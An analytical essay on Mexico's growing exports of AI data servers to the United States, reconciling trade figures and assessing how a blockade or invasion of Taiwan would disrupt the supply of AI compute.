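| *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* | Server sales to the United States | January to July 2026 | $46.9 billion | $53.5 billion |

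Most of the disagreement about 2025 comes from the use of different customs codes. Heading 8471 covers "automatic data processing machines", which include laptops and storage as well as servers. The coalition counts everything under that heading, and Kelly uses the same heading from the Mexican side. AI racks and compute trays fall under a narrower code within it, 8471.50, for processing units. CSIS doesn't give a code, but its $80 billion is close to the $80.5 billion of "computer processors" that Mexico News Daily says Mexico exported in 2025. Both figures probably cover 8471.50. If so, the extra $10 billion in the coalition's figure is mostly laptops, storage and similar goods. Taiwan's two figures nearly match because it sends the United States few of those goods.

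The 2026 totals are harder to reconcile because none of the three sources gives a tariff code. S&P's category grew by 211% in 2025, while heading 8471 as a whole grew by about 145%, so S&P's category is probably narrower. About 94% of those exports went to the United States over the past year. At that share, exports to the United States would be roughly $78 billion for the half-year, still $17 billion more than Banamex's figure.

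Banamex's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives Mexico 34.5% of American server imports and Taiwan 36%. At those shares, total imports would be $175 billion based on Mexico's $60.4 billion, but $201 billion based on Taiwan's $72.2 billion. The shares and the dollar amounts may come from different categories. The blog essay's totals are the smallest even though they cover an extra month, so its category must be narrower still. The ranking is more reliable than any of the totals, since both Banamex and the essay put Taiwan somewhat ahead of Mexico for the year to date.

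The same machine can appear twice in trade statistics. A Taiwanese compute tray is classified as a processing unit when it enters Mexico, and so is the rack that contains it when it leaves. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as in all of 2025, according to S&P Global. If nearly all of them went on to the United States, Taiwan supplied about $100 billion of the servers America received in those months, including the $72.2 billion that Taiwan shipped directly, according to Banamex. Mexico could overtake Taiwan in the import data simply because Taiwanese companies sent trays to Ciudad Juárez instead of finished racks to Texas.

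CSIS figures for 2025 support the same conclusion. US imports of servers and GPUs from Mexico rose by $40 billion that year, while Mexico's imports of the same items from Taiwan rose by $24 billion, or 60% as much. The $24 billion increase is plausible because Mexico's imports of all goods from Taiwan rose by roughly $29 billion, or 169%, to about $46.6 billion. Servers and GPUs would account for most of that rise. Mexico bought only $15.1 billion of servers from Taiwan in 2025, so at least $9 billion of the $24 billion increase was probably GPUs, which factories in Mexico then built into servers.

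The two flows grew together, which suggests that Taiwanese hardware is passing through Mexico, but customs data don't track individual chips across borders. Some of the hardware imported in 2025 may have stayed in Mexico or left in 2026. Other Taiwanese chips may have reached Mexico through the United States or a third country, and the $24 billion wouldn't include those. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of how much of a Mexican server is Taiwanese, and the real share could be higher or lower.

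### The trip back to Taiwan for packaging

In March 2026, CSIS reported that chips from TSMC's Arizona plants were still going to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and it expected that reliance to last until at least 2028. A chip made in Arizona could therefore cross the Pacific twice, going to Taiwan for packaging and then to Mexico for server assembly, before reaching a data center in Texas. Taiwan supplied 94% of US GPU imports as of January 2026, according to Emberland (2026).

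The date in that forecast roughly matches the industry's plans. Amkor, the American packaging company, said in October 2025 that its new Arizona plant would start production in early 2028. But a new plant takes time to reach full output, and American chip production will grow in the meantime, so some Arizona chips will probably still go to Taiwan for packaging after 2028.

With chip packaging in the United States, factories in Houston and Guadalajara could build servers around chips that had never passed through Taiwan. According to the blog essay, TSMC's Arizona plants could eventually supply servers made in Mexico. The number of such servers would still depend on how many chips American plants make. If American capacity triples between 2022 and 2032 as planned, the country could make nearly 30% of the world's advanced logic chips by 2032, according to CSIS. That would be enough for many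 AI servers, but most of the world's AI servers would still need chips from elsewhere.

### What dispersed assembly protects against

Plants in North America help most when something stops server assembly in Taiwan but leaves the island's chip and packaging plants running. A fire at a server factory could do this, as could an earthquake that damaged the assembly lines but not TSMC's plants. Disruption at Taiwan's seaports might have a similar effect. A finished rack can weigh more than two tonnes, but packaged chips are small and valuable enough to ship by air, so a company with assembly lines in Mexico could keep building servers with chips flown in from Taiwan.

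To reduce dependence on Taiwan, server plants in Mexico and the United States have to do more than final assembly. According to customs, Pegatron's operation in Mexico depends on Taiwanese factories to build the trays. If those factories stopped, it would run out of trays even if TSMC had plenty of chips. A plant that mounts chips on boards is a better backup. Wistron already makes Nvidia boards in volume in Dallas, and Foxconn's Guadalajara plant should do similar work at a larger scale.

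Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan, about a third of the value of its own server exports in the same months. By this rough measure, a sizable minority of Mexico's output relies on Taiwanese assembly, and much of the rest probably starts from chips, boards and other parts. The share that relies on Taiwanese assembly may be growing, since six months of server imports from Taiwan came to nearly double an earlier full year's total.

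The other limit is a lack of spare capacity. Foxconn's lines are fully booked, and an economist at the Mexican bank Banco Base said Mexico's computer factories had no room to produce more without new buildings. Exports have grown a lot since 2025, so companies have evidently been adding lines, but those are in use too. If Taiwan's assembly lines stopped tomorrow, plants elsewhere could fill the most urgent orders first, but other customers would have to wait.

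Having plants in several countries also helps protect Foxconn from changes in government policy. If the United States taxed servers made in Mexico, Foxconn could shift work to Houston, and if American labor proved too scarce or expensive, it could leave more of the work in Mexico. This kind of flexibility, which the Taipei Times gives as the reason for the company's expansion, does not help with a shortage of chips.

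## What a conflict over Taiwan would do to the supply of AI compute

If China cut Taiwan off, Foxconn's plants in Mexico and Texas could keep building AI servers until their chips ran out, probably within weeks. Data centers already in operation would keep running, so the main loss would be new compute. The size of that loss would depend on how long the interruption lasted and whether TSMC's plants survived.

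Bloomberg Economics (2026) modeled a blockade of Taiwan and a war between the United States and China. It assumed each would last a year to make the results comparable, though it expects a real blockade to end much sooner.

| First-year change | Blockade | US-China war |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% (about $10.6 trillion) |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| Chinese GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |

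In the model, factories cut output in line with the drop in chip supply, and Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2024. AI server output would probably fall by more than the 60% in the table, because Samsung and Intel make some of the advanced chips in phones and PCs but very few AI chips. Taiwan supplies 94% of US GPU imports, so American supplies of new AI servers could fall by around 90% once stocks ran out. This estimate is a rough inference from trade figures and doesn't appear in any published model.

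### A short blockade

In a blockade of up to about a month, shipping would stop first. Any racks and server parts that normally leave by sea would be stuck in Taiwan. Packaged chips could still leave by air if China blocked only the ports. But Bloomberg Economics describes a scenario in which China also patrols the air and makes planes bound for Taiwan declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. Many airlines would then probably stop flying there.

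Electricity would be the next problem. Taiwan generates almost half of its power from liquefied natural gas and can store only a few weeks' supply, according to FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan’s Energy Lifelines* (2025). Taiwan News reported that the gas ran out within 10 days in most of CSIS's blockade war games. Coal would last longer, so Taiwan could keep part of the grid running, and it would probably give chip plants priority.

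Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, has warned that a cut in Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry rejected the warning in July 2026 and said the chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry may well be right about a blockade of two or three weeks.

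Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks of a full blockade of Taiwan. That estimate covers all chip users. Stocks of AI chips are probably smaller than average, because the chips are so scarce that manufacturers have little reason to store them. Foxconn could still finish the servers and racks already on its lines.

Existing data centers would hardly be affected, since they don't need daily deliveries from Taiwan, but some new ones would open late. If TSMC had kept its plants running during the conflict, it could ship the chips that had piled up afterward, and much of the delay might disappear within a few months.

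### A long blockade

CSIS's 26 war games are the most detailed public work on a longer blockade. Each game simulated up to 20 weeks of ships trying to reach Taiwan, and the researchers calculated how the cargo that got through would affect the electricity supply. With no imports, coal would run out in week nine and electricity would fall to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025) reported that all manufacturing, including chip production, would stop at that level.

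By week nine, Foxconn's plants abroad would probably have used up their AI chips even without the power cuts, so the cuts matter more for the recovery. Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could take months if chip plants have stood idle. A three-month blockade could therefore interrupt deliveries for six months or more.

Taiwan could improve these odds. In a version of the game where it had stockpiled fuel and made other preparations, electricity was still at 80% of normal in week eight. American convoys could also help. In one game, they restored full power by week 20 after a low of 35%, but Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships, and hundreds of aircraft. China's losses were comparable, which is partly why Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?* that a blockade would be damaging and risky for Beijing.

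Foxconn's North American plants could still repair existing machines and build ordinary servers around Intel processors, but those processors can't replace Nvidia's chips for training large models. TSMC's Arizona plants would keep making AI chips, but until about 2028 most of those chips must be packaged in Taiwan. Amkor and others might package some of them elsewhere.

The supply of compute would stop growing while demand for it continued. If the world's installed compute had been doubling every year, a year without deliveries would leave it at half the level it would otherwise have reached. Chip failures would be a smaller problem, because at a failure rate of 5% a year, 95% of the chips would still work after a year. AI companies would have to divide a nearly fixed supply between their customers and their own research. Companies that own large data centers, such as Google and Microsoft,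 would be better placed than those that rent computing capacity.

### An invasion

An invasion could destroy the chip plants even if neither side meant to. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, and Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage to the plants may be unavoidable. Cyberattacks could cut power to the plants, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege.

Capturing the plants intact wouldn't necessarily restore supply for anyone. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, point out that TSMC depends on chemicals from Japan, design software from the United States and elsewhere, and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type. These countries could refuse to supply a plant under Chinese control. China would also need the cooperation of TSMC's engineers.

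Estimates of how long it would take to replace TSMC vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online forum post, cites one estimate that rival companies would need 20 months to catch up, and a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A commenter replied that estimates from 2022 are too gloomy because TSMC has since opened its Arizona plant. But 20 months looks optimistic for a full recovery, because rivals would have to match TSMC's output as well as its technology, and new chip plants take years to build.

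A conflict would cut Foxconn off from its headquarters and many of its engineers in Taiwan, as well as its chip supply. Its Mexican plants would also lose any partly built servers they normally get from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics assumes that trade between the United States and China would stop completely, in which case Foxconn's factories in mainland China couldn't supply American customers. After the first weeks, its North American plants would depend on whatever chips factories in Arizona could make and other companies could package.

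The data centers running on the day of the invasion might then hold most of the world's AI compute for years, which would make them obvious targets for sabotage. It's harder to say which country would have the advantage. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead, because China also relies on Taiwanese chips and would lose access to American ones. China's reliance on Taiwan may be changing, however. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC.

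### Do the chips protect Taiwan or endanger it?

According to the "silicon shield" theory, Taiwan's chip industry deters China from attacking, because China would lose chips it needs, and gives the United States a reason to defend Taiwan. Moving production to Arizona mostly affects the American reason. Supporters of the theory worry that the United States would be less willing to fight if it had its own chip supply.

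Pham and Scholten defend a revised version of the claim that Taiwan's chip industry deters China from invading. They accept that trade alone is a weak deterrent, since Russia invaded Ukraine and then found other buyers for its energy. An invader can also seize oil or farmland and use it, but TSMC's plants would be of little use to China without their foreign suppliers. If TSMC could run on Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, its plants would be a reason to invade. On this account, a few plants in Arizona barely weaken deterrence as long as China still can't replace ASML.

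Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Lawfare, 2025) that American export controls have made Taiwan's chip industry less of a deterrent to a Chinese attack. China can no longer buy the best chips made in Taiwan, so it has less to lose if production stops. The United States has more to lose, because its lead in AI depends on those chips. If Beijing believed the United States was close to an AI breakthrough, it might attack Taiwan partly to cut off the supply of chips. The incentive would be strongest before chip plants in Arizona made such an attack less useful.

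They hedge this claim heavily. They expect politics to remain the main influence on China's decision, and they list reasons for Xi Jinping to wait, including a weak economy and doubts about the army's readiness. Chinese leaders may also think predictions of human-level AI are hype.

Much of the criticism of the argument that its chip plants make Taiwan a target assumes that China would want to capture them. The Council on Foreign Relations reasons that China wouldn't be reducing its AI companies' reliance on TSMC if it wanted Taiwan for its chip plants, and Pham and Scholten show why capturing the plants would be disappointing. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument doesn't depend on capture, because China could slow American AI just by stopping the plants. The less China's own companies used TSMC, the less a shutdown would hurt China.

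The absence of a war so far doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides can explain it. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, complained at the CSIS launch that people credit deterrence whenever an attack hasn't happened, without studying why it hasn't. The best evidence would be whether Chinese leaders and military planners privately discuss chips as something China would lose in a war or as an American weakness.

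The timing of Chinese pressure is easier to observe. If the target argument is right, military activity around Taiwan should increase after American advances in AI or new export controls, and eventually ease as Arizona's output grows. If the shield restrains China or keeps America committed, pressure should increase as production leaves the island. So far politics seems to explain the timing better than either argument. A Bloomberg Economics index of tension, based on military activity and official rhetoric, peaked around August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It has been higher since President Lai Ching-te took office than in the two years before. But this is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a future American breakthrough in AI.

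### Foxconn's factories in mainland China

Beijing could also pressure Foxconn without a war. The company makes iPhones in very large factories on the mainland, and consumer electronics are still more than a quarter of its business. In *Big Tech in Taiwan*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2025) names Foxconn among the Taiwanese companies whose Chinese factories matter greatly to Apple. He warns that the Chinese government could coerce such companies in a conflict, but doesn't say how.

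*Internal Value Chains Remain Dependent on China* (Clemens, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, describes the case of Fortune Electric, a Taiwanese company that made transformers in Wuhan. The city rezoned its land and told it to move, and officials then held up the replacement factory with permit problems. Clemens thinks the authorities probably pushed the company out. Beijing might use the same method against Foxconn, but it would lose much more by doing so because Foxconn employs far more people in China.

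Inventec, the Taiwanese server maker discussed in the ITIF report, had about 60% of its production capacity in China in 2023. It has also advertised for engineers based in Shanghai and Chongqing who would spend up to half the year in Mexico. The body of the report doesn't mention Foxconn, but if Foxconn staffs its Mexican plants in a similar way, Beijing could slow them by keeping engineers in China.

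Closing Foxconn's mainland factories would hurt Apple much more than it would hurt AI companies. American cloud companies avoid Chinese suppliers for their US data centers, according to *Taiwan tech sector squeezed by AI market split* (Bruyas, 2026). Beijing's leverage over AI servers is therefore mostly indirect. It could threaten Foxconn's phone business to influence what the company does elsewhere.

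Some of Foxconn's customers have a similar problem. Bresnick examined 17 American technology companies that had helped Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion, comparing their investments, suppliers, research centers, data centers and job postings. Most of those that do business in both China and Taiwan have stronger ties to China, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Tesla. Google is the exception. None of the 17 had depended on Russia, so helping Taiwan could be a harder decision than helping Ukraine was.

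Bresnick calls the data incomplete, and none of the companies publishes its revenue from Taiwan. The study deliberately leaves out their dependence on Taiwanese chips, and Nvidia isn't one of the 17 companies. The study is therefore useful for guessing whether these companies would help Taiwan in a crisis, but it doesn't show that they would lose less from a war in Taiwan than from a break with China. For a company with a large AI business, the chips could easily matter more than everything the study counts.

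### AI forecasts and war forecasts

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Amkor's Arizona packaging plant isn't due to start production until early 2028, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. If these dates are right, the most important period in AI development will begin while nearly all new compute still depends on Taiwan.

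Xi has reportedly told the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027. An order to be ready doesn't mean he has decided to attack, and Swift thinks the date has received too much attention. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics considered both an invasion and a total blockade unlikely. It rated a further rise in tension without a major crisis as the most likely of its five scenarios for the next five years.

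*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters tend to ignore a war over Taiwan or assume AI would cause it. When the post was published, the odds of an invasion on Manifold, a prediction market, were 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought 22% was a bit high. These odds date from June 2026 at the latest, because the post gives Xi's age as 72. If the 22% was split evenly between 2026 and 2027, the chance for 2027 would be about 12% after a 2026 without an invasion. These markets probably don't count blockades, so the chance of a serious interruption to chip supplies would be higher than the chance of an invasion.

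Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objected that the post made the group's forecasts sound later than they were, and the author corrected it to say that only some of the forecasters expected superhuman AI in the 2030s. The group's newer forecasts further weaken the claim in the post's title. On these numbers, AI that can replace top researchers is more likely in 2027 than an invasion.

The post's main point still holds, because a war could change what happens next. Another commenter argued that an invasion in January 2027 could deny the leading AI company a tenfold increase in compute and so delay automated programming. A blockade late in the year would probably come too late to delay it, since developers would already have the chips they needed. But a company that had automated its research could run only as many AI researchers as its existing data centers allowed, so each lost shipment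 from Taiwan would set it back more than before. By Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's reasoning, that would also give Beijing more reason to stop the shipments.
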